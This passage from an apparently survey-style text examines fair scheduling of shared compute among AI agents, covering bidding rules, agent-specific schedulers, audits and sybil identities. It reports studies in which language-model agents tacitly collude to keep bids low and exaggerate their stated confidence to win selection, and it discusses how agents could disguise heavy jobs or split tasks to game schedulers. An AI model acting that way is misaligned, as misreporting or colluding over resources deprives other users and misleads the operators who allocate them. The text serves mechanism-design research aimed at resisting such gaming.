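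The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the bids total at most *n* budgets. Honest bidding therefore guarantees a proportional share, but it isn't always the best strategy. If Q bid 50 tokens on each type, P would get 6 points by bidding everything on the first type and 5.95 by bidding honestly.

An agent can also envy another's share. Suppose one agent values two resource types at 60 and 40 points and bids accordingly, while a second agent bids its whole budget on the first type and a third bids its whole budget on the second. The first agent gets 33.9 points but values the second agent's share at 37.5. Equal budgets also give urgent and trivial jobs the same bidding power, and an owner that can pass as two doubles its budget.

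### Language-model agents as bidders

Yao and colleagues had agents running on Gemini Pro repeatedly divide a resource under the Kelly rule. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but its net gain rises to 0.9. However, if one agent stays at 0.1, the other does best by bidding about 0.35, which raises its own net gain to about 1.21.

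Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round moved towards the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total gain over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. In a third version, the prompt explained that lowering all bids by the same factor would save everyone money. It also suggested signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. In three trials of ten rounds each, these agents moved close to the best joint outcome.

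Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that one agent can gain without another losing. But the third prompt nearly stated the strategy, so the Kelly results are stronger evidence that agents can follow a plan to keep bids low than that they would think of one. With more than two agents, cooperation failed when the agents saw only the sum of the bids instead of each bid, even though an agent needs only the sum to work out its gain.

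Cooperation that helps the bidders may harm the system. Whoever collects the payments receives 0.2 instead of 1. The division doesn't change when valuations are equal, but in tests with slightly unequal valuations, the agents still acted alike. Under the Kelly rule, agents that match each other's bids get equal shares, even if one of them has much more use for the machine, so the scheduler can learn little about value from the bids. When valuations differed greatly, the agents abruptly stopped cooperating and acted in their own interest.

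### Schedulers built for AI agents

*AgentRM* (She, 2026) describes a scheduler that sits between AI agents and the language models they call. The paper reviews problem reports from six agent frameworks. In one, background tasks blocked a user's message for more than six hours. In another, a runaway loop used up the request allowance shared by all the agents. Both problems were accidental, but an agent that exaggerated its needs could do similar damage.

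AgentRM adopts Dominant Resource Fairness for execution slots, tokens and memory, but doesn't test how fairly it divides them. Its experiments cover the part of the system that moves long-running tasks to lower-priority queues and frees slots held by stuck ones. In a simulation with 280 requests from ten agents, this system handled 24.5 requests per minute, compared with 14.6 when requests were served in order of arrival. That is a gain of 68 percent, not the 168 percent in the paper's summary. The simulation assumes that half of all stuck requests succeed when retried, which accounts for part of the improvement.

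None of the simulated agents tried to game the system. Lowering a task's priority according to its actual running time limits what an agent can gain by calling a long task urgent. But an agent might keep a high priority by splitting one long task into many short ones.

*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by when they would finish if they shared compute equally, then gives them priority in that order. Suppose one job needs a whole machine for an hour and another needs it for two. If they share it equally, the short job finishes after two hours and the long job after three. If the short job runs first with the whole machine, it finishes after one hour and the long job still finishes after three.

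Justitia has to estimate each agent's memory use over time in advance. The main limit is usually the GPU memory that holds a model's intermediate results, and each token the model generates takes up more of it. For a request with *p* input tokens and *d* output tokens, Justitia calculates memory use over time as $pd + d^2/2$, which combines the amount of memory used with the time it is in use. A small neural network for each type of agent predicts the agent's total from the prompt.

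Yang and colleagues tested Justitia on 300 agents with tasks such as checking code and merging documents. Average completion time was 57.5 percent lower than under VTC, a scheduler that prioritizes whoever has received the least service. Under Justitia, 92 percent of the agents finished no later than under VTC, and the most delayed agent took 26 percent longer.

Justitia doesn't rely on the agents' own estimates, so an agent can't move ahead just by claiming to need little compute. It still assumes that prompts and agent types accurately indicate how much compute a job needs. If the two-hour job looked like a half-hour job, it would go first and finish after two hours instead of three. The one-hour job would then finish after three hours, later than under equal sharing. Justitia doesn't revise an agent's place in the order after calculating it, so the two-hour job would keep its place despite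 the false estimate.

Yang and colleagues found that multiplying or dividing the true costs by random factors of up to three raised the average completion time by only 9.5 percent. They didn't test agents that deliberately disguise long jobs. Those agents' errors would all push in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

### Compared with Selfridge–Conway

Max–min and Dominant Resource Fairness avoid much of the difficulty of cake-cutting because they divide interchangeable units, while Selfridge–Conway also works when every hour has a different value. In the table, "efficient" means that no agent could have more without another having less, and the entries on envy apply to honest agents.

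| Rule | Envy | Can lying pay? | Efficient? | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge–Conway | none | yes, by up to two thirds of the cake | not always | 3 |
| Max–min, fixed needs | none | no | yes | any number |
| Dominant Resource Fairness, fixed needs and divisible tasks | none | no | yes | any number |
| Max–min on running totals, one resource | none | yes, by understating; at most 1.5 times the honest total | yes | any number |
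| Karma | none if no minimum share is guaranteed | yes, by understating with good foresight | yes | any number |
| LendRecoup | not studied, but none does worse than with its own units | yes, by understating now to gain later | yes | any number |
| Market with equal endowments | none | yes, by overstating | yes | any number |
| Kelly rule with payments | possible | bids are strategic | at least 75% of the highest total value in equilibrium | any number |
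| Justitia | not studied; delays are bounded if cost estimates are right | not studied | not proved | any number |

Dominant Resource Fairness is the better choice for agents with fixed needs and no preference between hours. Like Selfridge–Conway, it is envy-free, but it also ensures that agents gain nothing by lying. Selfridge–Conway has an advantage only when the agents want different hours, and a scheduler can't confirm those preferences from a usage log.

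## What can be checked when reports of value cannot?

A scheduler can check a report of need against the usage log, but the log can at most refute a report of value. If agent B claims to value the evening at 60 of its 100 points and then leaves the machine idle until midnight, the claim was probably false. But use doesn't confirm value, because B can keep the machine busy with useless work, as users did when they ran pointless loops to keep their dedicated machines.

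### Why users ask for too much

Users of research computers normally state a time limit for each job, and the scheduler stops any job that reaches it. Most users therefore ask for far more time than they need. On the Theta supercomputer, which ran 540,503 jobs in six and a half years, the median job used about 36.5 percent of its requested time, according to *SafeWall* (2026). The *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) puts the median at about 10 percent for completed jobs. Users pad memory requests too. On one cluster, fewer than half of jobs use even 50 percent of the memory they requested, according to *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026).

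For *FAIR-Compute*, a roadmap for British research computing, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run, fund or oversee such systems. They conclude that padding is permanent and should be modelled rather than treated as a bug. They also found that most usage accounts record how much capacity users reserve, not how much useful work it does, so a reserved but idle machine counts as busy.

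Their model treats a time request as insurance. A longer request lowers the risk that the scheduler stops the job early, but it usually means a longer wait, because a long slot is harder to fit into the schedule. The user chooses the request that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[V - \kappa W - h],$$

where *V* is the value of the finished job, *W* is the waiting time, κ is the loss per hour of waiting, and *h* is any penalty for a poor estimate.

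Suppose a job is worth 60 points and loses 2 for every hour it waits. It takes two hours with 90 percent probability and four hours otherwise. A two-hour request means waiting one hour, and a four-hour request means waiting three. The expected result depends on what the scheduler does about bad estimates:

| Rule | Request two hours | Request four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the job at its limit | 52.2 | 54.0 |
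| Stop it, and charge 2 points per unused hour | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| Pause it at its limit, and resume after three more hours | 57.4 | 54.0 |

Under the first rule, the agent does best by asking for four hours, although it will probably need only two. The charge makes the shorter request better, but one job in ten then fails after wasting two hours of machine time. If the job is paused instead and can resume where it stopped, the agent has no reason to ask for extra time and no work is lost. The agent wasn't lying when it asked for four hours, since it might have needed them, so a gap between request and use is weak evidence of a misreport unless it recurs.

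Zachariadis and colleagues recommend comparing what users request with what they use, and letting an account's record affect its future priority. They also recommend mild penalties that users can appeal, and a grace period for newcomers. Some British facilities already do something similar. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, reviews small allocations when their use falls below 50 percent and large ones when it falls below 80 percent.

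The project's simulations don't include users who choose their requests strategically, but they do show how changing some jobs affects others. When the researchers shortened 20 percent of the jobs in a busy synthetic workload, the average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes. The waits of many unchanged jobs also changed, and some became longer, because the scheduler reordered the queue. The experiment changed how long jobs actually ran, so it doesn't measure the effect of padded requests.

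Other simulations compared practical rules with a planner that knew every job in advance. Simple priority rules matched the planner on average waiting time without knowing what any job was worth, at 81 to 83 minutes against its 84. When 500 jobs had deadlines and values totalling 2,388 units, however, the planner finished every job on time, while three practical rules finished about 340 and kept only 1,552 to 1,612 units. Yet these rules kept the machines busier and roughly halved the average wait, so they would have looked better than the planner on the usual measures of performance.

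Zachariadis and colleagues attribute the loss to scheduling that ignores value. But two of the three rules gave some priority to deadlines or value and did no better than serving jobs in order of arrival. The planner's advance knowledge may therefore explain much of the gap. The roadmap proposes only a pilot of value-based priority, because users can exaggerate their urgency.

### Predicting needs instead of asking

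A scheduler can rely less on users' requests if it predicts needs from past jobs. *SafeWall* predicts a job's running time and adds a safety margin for each user. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule that shortens a requested time only within fixed limits and treats unfamiliar jobs differently from those that resemble earlier ones.

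AI agents may be poor judges of their own needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that models consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use in coding tasks. Two of them used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. Even a careful forecast can be far off, because token use can differ up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task (*TokenCast*, 2026).

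*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts an agent's memory use one action at a time, without asking the agent. Before each action, such as running a set of tests, a statistical model estimates the average and peak memory the action will need. The model uses the type of action, the text of the prompt and recent steps, and the memory that earlier actions in the same task used. After the action ends, its measured memory use is added to the record for later predictions.

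The scheduler counts more memory for each action as the machine fills up. If it expects an action to average 400 MB and peak at 1,000 MB, it counts 400 MB when no other action is running, 700 MB when other actions have taken half of the memory budget, and 1,000 MB when they have taken all of it.

The table compares three ways of predicting. An action counts as heavy if it uses more than 1,024 MiB, or about 1.1 GB. The last two columns show what happened when each predictor controlled the same workload on a machine with 8 GB of memory:

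| Prediction based on | Average error | Heavy actions identified | Correct when predicting "heavy" | Time to finish | Out-of-memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 199 MiB | 80% | 52% | 2,441 s | 0 |
| Memory used by the previous action | 154 MiB | 49% | 51% | 1,706 s | 2 |
| Context and recorded use together | 94 MiB | 83% | 77% | 1,276 s | 0 |

An agent can't get more memory under this system just by asking for it. But the predictor reads text that the agent helped to write, so an agent might disguise a heavy action as a light one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test agents that try to mislead the predictor. Their system limits the damage from wrong predictions by holding back agents whose memory use grows too fast when little memory is left. Without this control, the same workload took 44 percent longer and ran out of memory three times.

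### When an audit deters a lie

An audit checks some of the reports against evidence. Suppose a lie gains an agent *g* points, the scheduler audits with probability *p*, and a liar that it catches loses *F* points. If the agent cares only about its average result, the lie doesn't pay when

$$pF > g.$$

In the earlier Selfridge–Conway example, A valued the whole night at 60 points. It got 21.67 points by cutting honestly and 5.35 more with its boldest false cuts. If the scheduler audits one night in ten, the penalty has to exceed 53.5 points, or about two and a half nights of A's honest share, to outweigh that gain. If it audits every second night, the penalty only has to exceed 10.7 points.

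Real audits make mistakes. Let *d* be the chance that an audit catches a lie and *f* the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest report. A liar then loses *pdF* on average and an honest agent loses *pfF*, so the condition becomes

$$p(d-f)F > g.$$

If audits take place on one night in ten, catch 80 percent of lies (*d*) and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest reports (*f*), the penalty has to exceed 71 points to deter lying. An honest agent then loses about a third of a point per night to false accusations. If an auditor can't tell lies from honest reports, *d* equals *f* and no penalty is large enough. A's false cuts are an example, because an honest agent with a different valuation would have cut in the same places.

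Audits work very well where they can reveal value. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives an indivisible resource to one of *K* agents in each of *T* rounds. The planner can't charge money or take the resource back, but it can audit the winner afterwards and learn the resource's true value to that agent. It punishes an agent that lied by treating it less favourably in later rounds.

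Compared with always choosing the agent that values the resource most, the equilibrium analysed loses a total value of at most the order of *K*², regardless of the number of rounds, *T*. The number of audits grows no faster than *K*³ log *T*, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles this bound. The result extends to audits with some noise or distortion.

Dai and colleagues suggest using surveys, utilisation reports and operational audits to learn the true value. These are less convincing for compute. A survey produces another report from the owner that nobody can verify, while a utilisation report measures only what the job used.

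### Auditing an agent's confidence

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, audit reports that do have a right answer. In their main experiment, six AI agents each offer material in response to a search query and state how likely it is to be relevant. The platform selects the two agents that report the highest confidence, so each agent has a reason to exaggerate. The platform then audits agents at random, including those it didn't select, by checking whether their material was relevant.

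The Brier score is a standard way to reward honest confidence. An agent that reports probability *r* receives $1-(r-y)^2$, where *y* is 1 if the material proves relevant and 0 if it doesn't. The agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. But the score alone can't prevent exaggeration near the cutoff. If an agent believes 60 percent and needs more than 65 percent to be selected, reporting 66 percent lowers its expected score by only 0.06², or 0.0036, so it gains by exaggerating if selection is worth more than that.

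The mechanism, Audited Pivot Scoring, therefore deducts the benefit of being selected. It also charges a selected agent for the value lost by displacing others, and rewards it if an audit finds its material relevant. Because only some reports are audited, the mechanism scales up the payments that depend on audits. If it audits one report in ten, it multiplies these payments by ten.

The experiments compared each report with the confidence the same agent had stated before it knew the payment rule. In some of them, a tool showed the agent its expected payoff from every possible report, but the agent still chose what to report. The last column shows how many of the agents that should have missed the cutoff exaggerated enough to pass it:

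| Payment rule | Payoff tool? | Average gap between report and earlier belief | Passed the cutoff by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit of selection only | no | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | no | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier score, selection benefit deducted | yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

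Under the plain Brier score, agents exaggerated more when they had the tool, probably because it helped them find profitable lies. Deducting the selection benefit produced most of the improvement, and the extra charges in Audited Pivot Scoring added little. Zhou and colleagues didn't test their mechanism on language models without the tool, so agents that have to work out the incentives themselves may behave differently.

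Rare audits also make payments erratic. Auditing one report in ten, rather than all of them, made the variance of payments 15 times as high in the search task and 30 times as high in a second task, about database faults. A risk-averse agent may therefore have reason to misreport.

A compute scheduler could use this method for statements it can check against a log, such as the probability that a job will finish by midnight or stay below 4 GB. But the platform has to know the outside benefit an agent gets from being selected, and it doesn't know what an owner gains from an hour of machine time. When the platform's estimate of this benefit was off by 5 percent, Audited Pivot Scoring selected the same agents in the same order as honest reports would have in only 46.5 percent of cases.

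### Without a right answer

If no later event can show whether a report of value was true, a scheduler might look for indirect evidence. It could compare an agent's reports with those of other agents, but Dai and colleagues point out that this fails when the agents' values follow different patterns. Such differences are the main reason to use cake-cutting. Past reports aren't a reliable standard because agents may have manipulated them too.

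A scheduler can still check some of the facts behind a valuation. B's owner could show a contract that requires a result by midnight, and C's owner could show when its data will arrive. This evidence would support a claim that certain hours matter more than others, but not that an evening hour is worth exactly six times as much as a morning hour. For the exact values, the scheduler has to rely on rules that protect honest agents without any checks.

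### One owner with several agents

An owner can claim too many shares even when all agents report their valuations honestly. Suppose three owners enter one agent each, and a proportional procedure guarantees every agent a third of the resource. If one owner enters a second copy of its agent, each of the four agents gets a quarter, so that owner has half the resource and the other two owners have a quarter each. The division may still be envy-free among the four agents, because the procedure treats the copy like any other agent.

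Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, note that cake-cutting procedures generally let participants gain by using extra identities. In one of their examples, a reward of 10 is split equally among identities, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. If three others use one identity each, a participant earns 2.4 after costs with one identity, 3.8 with two, and at most about 6.8, with 14. An AI agent's owner could create extra identities by copying the agent, which may cost almost nothing.

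If the scheduler can't check identities, it can remove the incentive by handing out less as more agents appear. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that with *n* identities, the most it can distribute is a fraction

$$\frac{n}{2^{n-1}}$$

of the resource, if all identities get equal shares and extra ones must never pay, even when they are free. Three agents then get a quarter each, and the last quarter goes unused. If one owner adds a copy, each of the four agents gets an eighth, so the two copies together still get only a quarter. But with ten honest agents, the scheduler could distribute only about 2 percent of the resource.

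The scheduler can give shares to verified owners instead of agents. An owner can then run any number of copies, but they all divide one share. The scheduler can check an owner's identity against a contract or a billing account, which is far easier than checking what an hour is worth. Verification also makes penalties effective, because an owner can't escape a bad record by entering a new agent. Verification is less reliable when one person controls several companies, since each can pass as a separate owner.

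### Owners that work together

Separate owners can still coordinate their reports. Huang and colleagues calculate how much a group of *c* agents can gain by lying together under the Nash rule and two other common rules. Under probabilistic serial, every agent takes its favourite remaining good at the same speed until the goods run out. Under round-robin, agents take turns choosing indivisible items. A single liar can at most double its value under any of the three, but groups can do better:

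| Rule | Every member can gain up to | One member can gain up to, if no other member loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nash rule | 2 times its honest value | *c* + 1 times |
| Probabilistic serial | *c* + 1 times | *c* + 1 times |
| Round-robin | *c* + 1 times | no limit for groups of two or more |

These are worst cases, but the example behind the Nash rule's limits is simple. Suppose ten owners share ten machines for a night. Two of the owners, P and Q, can use any machine equally well, while the other eight owners can't use the first two machines. If everyone is honest, each owner gets the equivalent of one machine it can use.

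Now P and Q both claim that the first two machines are worthless to them. The Nash rule divides the other eight machines equally among all ten owners, so each gets 0.8 of a machine. Since nobody claims to want the first two machines, the scheduler may give them to P and Q, which then have 1.8 machines each. The other eight owners each lose a fifth of their compute. P and Q could also split their gains so that P has 2.6 machines and Q still has one.

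The usage log would reveal this lie by showing that P and Q ran jobs on machines they had reported as worthless. But they can avoid the contradiction by reporting a tiny value instead of zero. The Nash rule still gives the machines to P and Q, because nobody else wants them, and using the machines is consistent with their reports.
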